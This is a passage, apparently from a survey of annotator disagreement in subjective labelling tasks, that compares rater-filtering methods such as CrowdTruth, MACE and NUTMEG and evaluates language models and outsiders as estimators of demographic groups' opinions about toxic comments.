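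In the earlier example with six invented raters, A1 agrees with four of the other five on the first comment, one on the second, all five on the third and one on the fourth. That is 11 matches out of 20, so A1's WWA is 0.55. A1's similarity to the other raters' combined labels is 0.97, 0.24, 1 and 0.24 on the four comments, which averages to a WUA of 0.61. Multiplying WWA by WUA gives a first-round WQS of 0.34.

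| Raters | WWA | WUA | WQS after one round | WQS once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| A3, B1, B2 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| B3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

B3's score starts slightly above those of A1 and A2 and ends slightly below them. B3 alone called the first comment inoffensive, and that comment has a fairly high quality score because everyone else agreed about it. A1 and A2 were outvoted only on the second and fourth comments, which count for less because they divided the raters more. Dumitrache and colleagues wanted this allowance for ambiguity.

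The allowance doesn't protect a minority very well, though. A1 and A2 gave identical answers and still score far below the three raters who outnumber them. A seventh rater who clicked "not offensive" four times without reading anything would get the same first-round score as A1.

### Methods that estimate error rates

Dawid and Skene's method, unlike CrowdTruth, tries to infer the correct labels. It usually starts from the majority labels and counts how often each rater departs from them. It then uses those error rates to re-estimate the labels, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Because it estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, it can correct for habitual errors. If a rater misread the scale and always gave the opposite answer, CrowdTruth would give that rater a score near zero, but the answers would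 still be quite useful for inferring the correct labels with Dawid and Skene's method.

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, uses a simpler model of raters. On each item, a rater gives the correct label with some probability, called competence, and otherwise answers out of habit. The method estimates each rater's competence and habit, so it can represent a rater who nearly always clicks "not offensive".

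Dawid-Skene and MACE both assume that each item has a single correct label, which fails when groups really disagree. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority group, labelling 500 items. The more items the two groups disagreed about, the more often both methods got the minority's label wrong. NUTMEG extends MACE by giving each group its own correct label. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

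The simulation suits NUTMEG because every member of a simulated group holds the same opinion. Real raters are much less uniform. NUTMEG would presumably still give a lower competence score to a Republican who honestly disagrees with other Republicans.

### What happened when the low scorers left

Pandita and colleagues removed every rater with a WQS below 0.1, a cut-off they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. VOICED lost 25 of its 726 raters and about 5% of its ratings. The toxicity sample lost 17 of its 803 raters and about 2% of its ratings.

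| Party | VOICED: raters removed | VOICED: alpha | Toxicity: raters removed | Toxicity: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 of 247 | 0.176 → 0.238 | 3 of 352 | 0.283 → 0.293 |
| Republicans | 9 of 262 | 0.139 → 0.167 | 12 of 232 | 0.185 → 0.307 |
| Independents | 8 of 217 | 0.208 → 0.251 | 2 of 219 | 0.292 → 0.294 |

In VOICED, the removals were spread evenly across the parties. In the toxicity sample, the filter removed about 5% of Republicans and 1% of everybody else. Of the 17 raters it removed, 12 were Republicans. Removing 17 raters at random would include 12 or more Republicans less than once in a thousand tries.

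The low agreement among Republicans was the best-supported part of the paper's main finding, and in the toxicity sample it depended on these twelve people. Without them, Republicans have an alpha of 0.307, almost exactly the median for shuffled groups after filtering (0.304). The alpha for Republican men rises from 0.155, the lowest of any group, to 0.372, the second highest. In VOICED, Republicans still have the lowest alpha of the three parties.

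Twelve careless raters may have made Republicans look more divided than they are, or the filter may have removed twelve Republicans with unusual opinions. Agreement among the remaining Republicans rose, which is weak evidence of carelessness, because removing people who voiced a view that Republicans share should have lowered it. The twelve may still have been sincere, with opinions that few others hold. Each rater's score in the toxicity sample is also based on very few comments.

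Although the removals in VOICED were balanced, they apparently included no Democratic men. That group's alpha, negentropy and plurality size are the same to three decimals before and after filtering. The eight Democrats removed would therefore have been women or people who hadn't given a gender. Alpha among Democratic women rose from 0.167 to 0.305. Among Independent women it fell from 0.154 to 0.110, one of the few decreases.

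Filtering also weakens the claim that Democrats are the worst at predicting other groups. Republicans no longer predict Independents better than Democrats do, since both now have an XRR of 0.200. Independents still predict each party better than the other party does, but their lead over Democrats in predicting Republicans shrinks from 0.036 to 0.025.

### Why agreement had to rise

WQS measures how much a rater agrees with other raters, so removing people with a low WQS will nearly always raise agreement. Among the six invented raters, alpha is 0.32. Removing everyone whose settled WQS is below 0.5 leaves only A3, B1 and B2, and alpha rises to 1. The example doesn't establish which raters were right about the second and fourth comments, and alpha would rise just as much if only A1 and A2 had understood them.

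Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that the rise isn't surprising and that CrowdTruth is designed to remove disagreement. The median alpha of shuffled groups also rose, from about 0.16 to 0.20 in VOICED and from 0.27 to 0.30 in the toxicity sample, as one would expect if filtering simply makes the whole pool more alike.

Scoring raters on half of their comments and measuring agreement on the other half would remove part of the circularity. If removing the low scorers still raised agreement, they would at least be people who disagree persistently, not people who had bad luck with a few comments. But people with unusual values also disagree persistently, so this wouldn't show that the low scorers were bad raters.

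An agreement filter can remove the most accurate raters if most of the others are wrong. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition in detecting sexism, had 176 crowdworkers label 200 entries whose correct labels were known, with seven workers per entry. The majority vote was right on 96% of the 57 sexist entries but only 4% of the other 143. A rater who knew all the correct answers would have been outvoted on about 140 of the 200 entries, and an agreement filter would probably have removed that person first. The organisers also trained 19 women to label the same entries, and their majority vote was right 96% of the time.

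### Telling carelessness from dissent

Some low scorers are careless. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), crowdworkers labelled Reddit submissions as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than expected, so the researchers looked through the answers and found that several of the most productive workers hadn't read the text. Some answered at random, and others used a fixed pattern to finish quickly. All the workers had met the site's usual entry requirements, including an approval rate of at least 98%. The researchers removed anyone who matched the majority of the other raters less than a quarter of the time, and had the affected submissions labelled again.

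That rule seems reasonable for this task. Most submissions were plainly "neither", so a person who read them would match the majority far more than a quarter of the time. The rule would miss a worker who clicked "neither" every time, though. Attentive people disagree about offensive comments, so for that task a dataset builder needs evidence that doesn't depend on agreement with other raters' opinions.

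| Check | Careless rater | Attentive dissenter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks and obvious items | Often fails | Passes | Tests only a few moments |
| Repeated items | Changes answers | Gives the same answer | Someone who always clicks "no" also passes |
| Response times | Too fast to have read the text | Ordinary | A slow rater may be doing something else |
| Internal consistency | Labels similar comments differently | Has a coherent pattern | Somebody has to decide which comments are similar |

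Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, used two of these checks on nine people who labelled 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments for sexism. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect read each comment. The researchers hid 450 clear cases among the comments, and each rater labelled between 95% and 100% of them correctly. They also repeated 96 comments in later batches, and raters gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.86. But the kappa between raters was only 0.53, and raters disagreed on about a third of the comments.

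As a rough estimate from these figures, two raters with identical views who slipped as often as these did would disagree on about 7% of comments. The actual pairs disagreed on about 23%, so slips explain less than a third of the disagreement. Most of the rest looks like lasting differences between people. In the Moroccan group, one rater called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%. Bazaid and Zubiaga note that clear cases can't show whether a rater's threshold is right, because raters with different thresholds would label them the same way.

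Other projects use such checks but differ in how they handle disagreement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments about immigrants, the researchers excluded one candidate who failed the attention checks and another who passed them but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether a comment was negative. The second candidate may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative, and asking for a few explanations would probably have shown which.

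*CEI* (2026), a benchmark about implied meaning, checked for raters who gave the same answer to more than 80% of the items and for answers that took under 3 seconds or over 10 minutes. It flagged 2.6% of 900 answers and excluded nobody. It treated low agreement on an item as a reason for expert review. Rastogi and colleagues also combined automatic flags with a manual review, which considered whether a rater's inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation. These procedures take more work than a cut-off, but they are much less likely to remove somebody for a difference of opinion.

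Internal consistency is the hardest of the four to measure. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that raters who disagree with each other about a subjective question should still agree with themselves. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, tried to measure this with a language model, using VOICED and a larger sample of the same toxicity data. The model is given ten of a rater's labels and predicts the rest. If its F1 score is below 0.45, the method treats the rater as inconsistent and removes them.

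Some of the raters it caught look careless. One had labelled "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual joke as inoffensive. The evidence of carelessness is less convincing for another rater, who saw two comments against government control of abortion and called only one offensive. That comment also complained about rioting and expressed reservations about abortion, while the other attacked the religious right. A firmly pro-choice rater could give those labels and be consistent.

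ARTICLE and CrowdTruth mostly flag different people. Dutta and colleagues compared the sets of raters each method flags using Jaccard similarity (the number of people in both sets divided by the number in either). For VOICED, the similarity is between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on the language model. They flagged raters who scored below the median. If they did this for CrowdTruth too, each set would be about half the pool, and two random halves would have a similarity of about 0.33. The overlap would then be smaller than expected by chance, so raters who score poorly on one method would tend to score well on the other.

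This doesn't establish which method is better. ARTICLE's results are circular, like CrowdTruth's, because removing people who are hard to predict makes the remaining labels easier to predict. ARTICLE also removes far more people, about 45% of the raters in VOICED and 30% in the toxicity data. Many toxicity raters labelled only about 20 comments, which leaves ten for the test, and an F1 score from ten comments is very noisy. Dutta and colleagues concede that the method needs more labels per rater and can't reliably recognise justified disagreement.

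### Do agreement filters catch spammers?

The most direct test uses datasets whose creators had already identified the bad raters by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets in *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found two suitable. One was DICES-350, including the 19 raters whom its creators had dropped. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked raters by WQS, by MACE competence and by average kappa with other raters, and removed the lowest scorers one by one.

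Keeping all 123 raters in DICES-350 classifies 104 of them correctly, or 85%. A filter can beat that baseline only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers. MACE and kappa beat it when they removed very few raters, and did best when they removed 2% to 4% of the pool. CrowdTruth and random removal quickly fell below the baseline. On the survey, no method beat keeping everyone.

The filters did badly because most of the spammers had label patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their labels were less random than those of honest raters. In a task where honest people disagree, someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others quite well. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers of this kind, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to find them. All three methods were good at finding artificial spammers who answered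 at random, but real spammers seldom did that.

The filters also removed honest dissenters. As they removed more people, the remaining labels became less varied, especially with CrowdTruth, and the average label on each item moved away from the average among honest raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters with such methods and also using attention checks or timing. Pandita and colleagues stayed under 5% overall in both datasets, which limits the harm, but their method was the weakest of the three on DICES-350.

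Two datasets are a small sample, and nobody knows for certain who the spammers were. But the original creators judged who was a spammer partly by labelling behaviour, which should have made the task easier for filters that also use it.

Filtering can also change how people rate. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, discusses exams in which two judges mark each piece of work and, if their marks are far apart, a third mark replaces the more discrepant one. Judges whose marks are discrepant too often face retraining or dismissal, so they learn to give the mark they expect from the other judge. Their marks agree more but contain less independent information about the work. Crowdworkers have the same incentive if they know they may lose pay for low agreement.

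### Two attempts to change how raters read

Dataset builders can also try to improve the raters they have. If agreement were a good sign of quality, raters who thought harder about a text should agree more. Two recent experiments tried to get raters to think about other people's experience or their own, and agreement rose in one and fell in the other.

Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling In Their Shoes*, primed crowdworkers to consider perspectives other than their own before they looked for sexist content. Primed raters matched the consensus of experts 8 to 20 percentage points more often than unprimed ones. The paper also reports that primed raters agreed with one another much more. In this study, agreement and apparent quality improved together, as the traditional view predicts.

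The result depends on accepting the experts as the standard. That is reasonable if a platform wants to apply the experts' definition of sexism, and Kwon and colleagues report that the gains remain when they allow for possible expert bias. But the claim of better labels still depends on the comparison with experts, because the rise in agreement alone could equally reflect a shared stereotype, as with vicarious ratings.

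Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked some raters to draw on their own lives. All 104 raters judged ten posts each about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Sixty of them first read about a local controversy and had a short conversation with a language model about how their background related to it. The model turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

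Raters who had the conversation gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78). Their answers also varied more, and their alpha was lower (0.066 against 0.111). Carelessness could also widen the spread, but careless raters should work faster and write shorter explanations. Both groups wrote about 63 words per explanation and spent more than three minutes on each post, with no significant difference between them.

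The fall in agreement is less certain than the rise in perceived harm. Both alphas are close to zero, partly because Munir and colleagues wrote the posts so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently. In the immigration scenario, which had over half of the raters, alpha was slightly higher after the conversation (0.096 against 0.082). The overall drop comes from the religion and gender scenarios, which each had only 12 raters per condition. The spread of answers, which increased on 20 of the 30 posts, is better evidence that agreement fell.

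The conversation may also have suggested ideas to the raters. Of twelve stories that the researchers checked, five contained something the rater hadn't said. There was no outside standard for how harmful the posts were, so the study can't show that the new labels were more accurate. It does suggest that agreement can fall while raters work just as hard. A manager who saw only the agreement scores might conclude that the conversation had made the raters careless, and a CrowdTruth filter would tend to give them lower scores.

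The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Kwon and colleagues wanted raters to apply a concept that experts had agreed on, so raters who understood it better could be expected to agree with each other. Munir and colleagues chose posts whose meaning was supposed to depend on the reader, so readers who thought about their own lives had more reason to disagree.

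## Estimating a group's opinion from outsiders and from language models

A vicarious rating is a single label, so it can't show that a group is divided. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of whether women would find it toxic. The answer is a perspective-taking estimate, which can reflect disagreement within the group.

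One comment in their study claims that people would be outraged at the genital cutting of girls but accept circumcision. Of the women who rated it for themselves, 53% called it toxic, compared with 36% of the men. Another comment is a string of sexist abuse, which 98% of women and 95% of men called toxic. If the question is whether most women find a comment toxic, the answer is yes for both, which hides the difference between 53% and 98%. Asked about the first comment, the same question gets a yes for women and a no for men, although their rates differ by 17 percentage points.

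A percentage may not show how widely a group's ratings are spread. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest level and two the middle one. Two women chose the lowest level, one the middle and one the highest. In both groups, half of the raters chose the middle level or above and the average rating was the same, but only the women were sharply divided.

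### What more outsiders can and can't fix

When several outsiders (people who don't belong to the target group) estimate a percentage, one would normally average their answers. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give the expected squared error of an average of $k$ estimates:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimators' average bias, $V$ is the variance of one estimate, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between two estimators' errors after subtracting the bias. Errors can be correlated because the outsiders read the same news or share habits of speech. Only the last term shrinks as more people answer.

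Suppose outsiders overestimate by 10 percentage points on average, so $\mu$ is 0.10, and suppose $V$ is 0.04 and $\gamma$ is 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.01, the shared errors add 0.008, and the last term is $0.032/k$.

The alternative is to ask members of the group (insiders) for their personal ratings. A random sample of insiders gives an unbiased estimate, but each insider supplies only a yes or a no. For a group that splits evenly, the estimate from $k$ insiders has an expected squared error of $0.25/k$.

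| Number of people | Outsiders' estimates | Insiders' personal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.2500 |
| 5 | 0.0244 | 0.0500 |
| 11 | 0.0209 | 0.0227 |
| 14 | 0.0203 | 0.0179 |
| Unlimited | 0.0180 | 0 |

One outsider's estimate of a group's opinion is as accurate as an estimate from five insiders' own answers, because a single yes or no gives little information about a percentage. But 11 insiders are more accurate than five outsiders, and 14 are more accurate than any number of outsiders.

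The outsiders' advantage also depends on the group being divided. If 95% of the group would call a comment toxic, the insiders' error is only $0.0475/k$. With the same bias and variance as before, three insiders would then have a smaller error than any number of outsiders.

Checking whether outsiders' estimates agree can't reveal a bias that the outsiders share. In the example, the expected variance among the estimates for a comment is $(1-\gamma)V$, or 0.032, which is the part of the error that averaging removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from bias and shared errors, which don't affect how much the estimates differ from one another.

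Outsiders can agree more and still produce a worse estimate. If $\gamma$ were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the variance among the estimates would fall to 0.008 and the outsiders would seem much more reliable, but the error that no number of outsiders can remove would rise from 0.018 to 0.042. Something like this may have happened when Democrats and Independents answered for Republicans in VOICED.

Amin and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. They imagine an older rater who estimates how Generation Z would judge a comment with the slang word "slay". The rater may think mainly of the few young people they know, who aren't typical, and may also read the word as violent and assume that young people do too. If each mistake moves the estimate by 5 percentage points in the same direction, the total bias is 10 points and its square is 0.01, twice the sum of the two separate squares.

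They argue that people often make both mistakes together, because a person's identity affects both whom they know and how they read a comment. They think this is less likely in language models, which learn about groups mostly in one stage of training and learn how to answer in another. This is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it directly, because nobody can observe the two parts of the bias separately.

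### Outsiders compared with insiders

Duan and colleagues took 120 comments from a hate speech dataset that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2020. Half of the comments targeted women and half targeted men, and they ranged evenly from mild to severe. To establish the true percentages, 546 people in the US each gave their own judgment of 24 comments, so about 54 women and 54 men judged each comment. Another 258 people then estimated the percentages, some for one gender and others for both at once.

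When every answer cost the same, personal ratings had a lower error than estimates of the group's opinion at every budget. The estimates varied less, but their large bias outweighed this. The real estimators therefore did much worse than the hypothetical outsiders in the table, one of whom did as well as five insiders. People did somewhat better when they estimated for their own gender.

Assuming that estimates cost the same as personal ratings may also favor the estimates. The study paid 1.20 dollars for personal ratings of 24 comments and 1.60 dollars to people who gave estimates for the same number.

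Outsiders can give a more accurate estimate than insiders when insiders are expensive and the budget is small. Duan and colleagues assumed that an insider's answer costs ten times as much as an outsider's, which might be realistic for a group that is hard to find. Outsiders then had the lower error at budgets of up to ten units. But ten units buy ten outsiders' answers or one insider's, so the outsiders were being compared with a single yes-or-no answer.

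Asking outsiders about men and women at the same time reduced their bias and extended the range of budgets at which they gave the better estimate. This adds little work, since the rater has already read the comment.

The best results on a small budget came from combining many outsiders with a few insiders. Duan and colleagues model each outsider's estimate as the true percentage plus a personal bias and some random error. Each outsider has one bias for comments that most of the group finds toxic and another for the rest, because people tended to underestimate the first kind and overestimate the second. The method then works as follows:

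1. Subtract each outsider's current bias from their estimates and average the results, which gives a new percentage for each comment.
2. Compare each outsider's estimates with these percentages to update the biases.
3. Repeat both steps. At a chosen round, blend each comment's percentage with the average of one to three insiders' answers, then continue for a few more rounds.

Insiders' answers are essential because outsiders' estimates contain no information about a bias that all the outsiders share. If we raise every comment's percentage by 10 points and lower every outsider's bias by 10 points, the model fits the estimates about equally well, but we can use insiders' answers to tell which version is right. One insider's answer is a very noisy guide to a single comment, but one insider's answer on each of 120 comments would be enough to estimate the outsiders' average bias to within about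 5 points.

Adding insiders' answers almost always improved the outsiders' estimates. At large budgets, though, personal ratings alone were usually best. The combination was best over a wider range of budgets when insiders cost more.

The method has several settings, such as how much weight to give the insiders and when to bring them in. Duan and colleagues chose these by cross-validation on comments whose true percentages they presumably knew from about 54 raters. A project that can't find many insiders wouldn't have such comments, so it would have to use settings from another group without knowing whether they carry over.

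### Language models as outsiders

Amin and colleagues gave language models the same task on the same 120 comments. They also recruited 97 non-binary people, some to give personal ratings and others to estimate how non-binary people would answer. The models received the same definitions of toxicity as the human raters and answered with a percentage. The study tested models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral 3 families, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

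The main comparison used GPT models. For every gender, a single model estimate had a lower error than a single estimate from a person. For women's opinions, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's personal ratings.

Three to five ratings aren't a high standard, though. On a comment that splits women evenly, the average of three ratings is typically wrong by 29 percentage points and the average of five by 22. A model that matches them is useful to a project that would otherwise ask three people, but it is a poor substitute for asking 50.

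Asking the model again barely reduces the error, because it gives nearly the same answer each time. In the formula, $V$ is already small, so most of the remaining error is bias. Averaging models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the average was often less accurate than the best single model.

The training that makes models consistent may also make them more biased. Amin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. For Gemma 3 12B, the variance fell from about 0.033 to 0.001, while the average bias rose from 0.009 to 0.098. Ministral 3 14B followed the same pattern. (The low average bias of the earlier version doesn't mean that it was right about individual comments, since overestimates on some comments cancel underestimates on others.)

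The trained versions still had lower error for a single estimate because their answers varied much less. But anyone who judged accuracy by how consistent the answers were would greatly overrate the trained versions.

Some models beat the human estimators and others didn't, and larger models weren't always better. Adding three comments with their true percentages to the prompt made GPT-OSS 120B more accurate but GPT-5.1 less accurate. A project therefore can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

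### Narrower and rarer groups

The models' errors were slightly larger for non-binary people than for women and men. Amin and colleagues suggest this is because non-binary people appear less often in the training data. But only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment, compared with about 54 women and 54 men. On an evenly split comment, a percentage from 15 raters is typically off by about 13 points, so even a perfect estimate of the group's opinion would appear to have a considerable error.

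To test more groups, Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, the chatbot safety ratings described earlier. They asked 16 models about college-educated people, then college-educated women, then college-educated Black and Latina women. Every model's error rose as the group narrowed.

Sampling noise may also explain part of this. Only 28 of the 57 women in DICES-350 are Black or Latina, counting all levels of education. The same people rated every conversation, so a few strict raters in a small group would raise the group's percentage on every conversation, which would look like a consistent bias in the model.

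Noise can't be the whole explanation, because errors were also generally higher for Black raters than for White raters, although DICES-350 has almost the same number of each. When the researchers narrowed the group from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to those with at most a high school education, several models' estimates became more accurate, perhaps because young men with little formal education are well represented online. A project therefore can't tell from a group's size alone whether a model will estimate its opinions accurately.

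A model can get a low error even if its estimates don't depend on the group. Men and women agree about many comments, so an estimate of what people in general think will often be close for both. Amin and colleagues checked for this by comparing, for each comment, the estimated difference between two groups with the actual difference.

For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating for their own gender, 0.35 for people estimating for the other gender, and 0.34 for the best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimators but only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning. Of the 19 models and settings, only GPT-5.1 at low or medium effort came close to the human estimators.

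Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues say this is because the two groups mostly agreed, and they report a spread of only about 0.032 in the differences. That figure is hard to reconcile with 15 non-binary raters per comment, since one person's vote changes the group's percentage by almost 7 points.

The comparison between men and non-binary people matters most for anyone who wants group estimates. The main reason to ask about groups, rather than how toxic a comment is in general, is that the groups may differ. The estimates therefore need to capture those differences accurately, and most of the models did this badly.

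### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Amin and colleagues found that asking a model to reason about a comment before answering often did not help and sometimes made the error much larger, especially for non-binary people.

One comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen 3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, after reasoning that the insult was aimed at men and that non-binary people aren't men. The actual figure was 89%. Most people apparently reacted to the comment's hostility, whoever its target was.

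Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift. The model starts from the question of how people would react, but its reasoning shifts to whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. Human raters can make the same substitution, but it is unusually easy to see in the model's reasoning traces.

In the reported examples, reasoning lowered the estimates. This helped Qwen 3 8B, whose average estimate without reasoning was 79%, well above the true average of 63%. It hurt Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, whose estimates were already slightly too low at 61% and 59%. A shift in a consistent direction is fairly easy to correct by collecting a few personal ratings.

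### Giving a model a group identity

Many researchers instead tell the model to answer as a member of a group. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* included an early test of this method on political comments. The researchers told GPT-3.5 that it was a registered member of one party and asked how offensive a comment would be to a member of another. Its answers agreed more with the majority vote of the nine automatic classifiers than with the human raters.

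GPT-3.5 is now very old, so that result is weak evidence about current models. The question format would be a problem for newer models too, because it requires the model to give one label for a whole party.

Asking one model to play several people can also produce too much agreement. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 13B descriptions of the people who had labelled two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, alpha was 0.35 for the human raters and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the simulated ones, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. On abusive messages to chatbots, it was 0.65 for the human raters and between 0.60 and 0.91 for the simulated ones.

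These simulated raters are all the same model, so they share its errors, and their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right. In the Brexit comparison, the question in the sample prompt is whether a tweet expresses hate towards Brexit, but the human raters labelled hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. Some of the mismatch with human labels may come from this difference.

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested three newer but fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B) on the full hate speech dataset from which the 120 comments came. For five pairs of groups, such as men and women or Christians and atheists, each model labelled comments as a member of each group. The table shows how far the two groups in each pair agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa. For the human groups, this is the agreement between their majority votes.

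| Pair | Human groups | Nemo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.258 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.512 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.209 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.292 |

The table compares a model's simulated men only with its simulated women, never with real people. On that comparison, Nemo seems to do very well on everything except ideology, and Piot and Parapar suggest that it may be the best choice where differences between groups matter. But when the researchers compared Nemo's labels with the majority vote of all human raters, kappa was between −0.04 and −0.02, no better than chance. Nemo's simulated men and women disagreed about as often as real men and women do, but not about the same comments.

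Llama did better when the prompt told it to predict another group's reaction. For example, when it answered as a woman, its labels had a kappa of 0.03 with the men's majority vote. When the prompt asked it to predict, as a woman, how men would react, the kappa rose to 0.43. Across all ten combinations, Llama's predictions had a kappa of 0.39 to 0.51 with the group whose reaction it was predicting.

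Much of that gain may just undo the harm from the first prompt. When the prompt gave Llama no identity, its kappa with the human majority was between 0.50 and 0.73, although on a different and much smaller set of comments. The plain prompt is therefore the right baseline, and it isn't clear that asking for another group's view improves on it.

Piot and Parapar also tested whether the models reproduced how people's agreement with others changes when a comment targets their own group. Black and gay raters agreed more with everyone else about comments that targeted their own group than about other comments, while the other six groups in this test agreed less. Llama's agreement with human raters shifted in the same direction for six of the eight groups, all except women and White raters, although the shift was small for men and Christians. Nemo matched the direction for four groups and Qwen 3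 for five, about what chance would give. No model reproduced the human patterns across all the tests.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt and the size of the model, which can make men and women appear to disagree strongly or hardly at all. With a one-line identity, the men and women Llama simulated had a kappa of 0.26. A longer description of how identity shapes a person's values raised this to 0.58, and an invented life story raised it to 0.94, far above the human value of 0.65. The larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.90 with the one-line identity and gained nothing from predicting the other gender.

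### Results from newer and larger sets of models

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five possible ratings with the actual spread of ratings in each group.

When the prompt named no identity, the models' predictions were generally closest to the ratings of White, college-educated raters. Naming a group tended to move the predictions towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This shift was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes, such as race and gender, made it worse. This shift appeared only in instruction-tuned models.

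An average over all groups would not have shown this, because the improvements for some groups cancelled the losses for others. The estimates for individual groups are noisy, since each text had only about six ratings and a group's spread often comes from a few people. The researchers repeated the analysis with two measures that are less sensitive to this and reached the same conclusion.

In the most recent test, *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) check whether a model can replace one rater on a panel. They draw several human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's label, measure how much alpha changes, and repeat this with many random samples. By default, a model passes if they can be confident that it raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%.

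On DICES-350, Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models passed the test for the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated it within demographic groups, only Gemma passed for every group, and the others failed for Latino raters. Gemma is by far the oldest and smallest of the four, so newer models don't necessarily represent groups better.

The test is stricter for groups that agree more, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the models are worst at estimating Latino raters' opinions. With the alphas given earlier (0.215 for Latino raters and 0.145 for White raters) and the default margin, a model has to preserve about 63% of the agreement among Latino raters but only 41% among White raters. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which would exclude many of the groups in this dataset.

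Omar and colleagues designed their main test for projects that need one label per item. In the experiments where models play a member of a group, the models also mostly give one person's answer. Neither shows directly how well the newest models estimate percentages, which may be an easier task. Amin and colleagues cite work by Meister and colleagues in which models described the spread of opinion in a group more accurately than they reproduced it by playing its members. A project that needs a percentage should therefore ask the model to estimate it, rather than have the model play the group's members.

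### Accuracy and participation

Even an accurate estimate of how a group would vote gives its members no say in the decision. If a platform sets rules about insults to disabled people, disabled users can reasonably expect a say in those rules. Asking them also lets them object to the question, refuse to take part, or point out an insult that nobody else recognises.

Amin and colleagues reply that they are comparing how accurately different methods estimate a group's average opinion on a given budget, not proposing to replace participation. They accept that direct participation may matter more than accuracy in high-stakes decisions, and recommend that people regularly check the models' estimates. Models would handle the routine estimates, leaving scarce insiders free for cases that depend on context. Duan and colleagues also say they don't advocate replacing insiders, and their best method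 for small budgets still needs some.

This answers the objection in principle, but in practice people are most tempted to use estimates when a group is small or hard to recruit. Those are often the groups for which models make the largest errors and the fewest insiders are available to notice them. Piot and Parapar therefore want members of the affected communities to evaluate such a system before anyone uses it for moderation.

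Taking part also has drawbacks for the participants. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that uses human ratings to correct a model's output and collects more ratings from the groups for which the model does worst. This uses the budget efficiently, but members of those groups do more of the work. Detailed demographic records could also make them identifiable. The researchers call for fair pay and raise concerns about privacy and informed consent.

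How much participation a project needs from insiders depends on how it uses the estimates. A moderation team can reasonably use them to decide which comments insiders should read first, since a mistake only changes the order of the queue. It would be wrong for the team to announce that Black users find its rules acceptable if its only evidence is a model's estimate.

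## What disagreement does to the models trained on the labels

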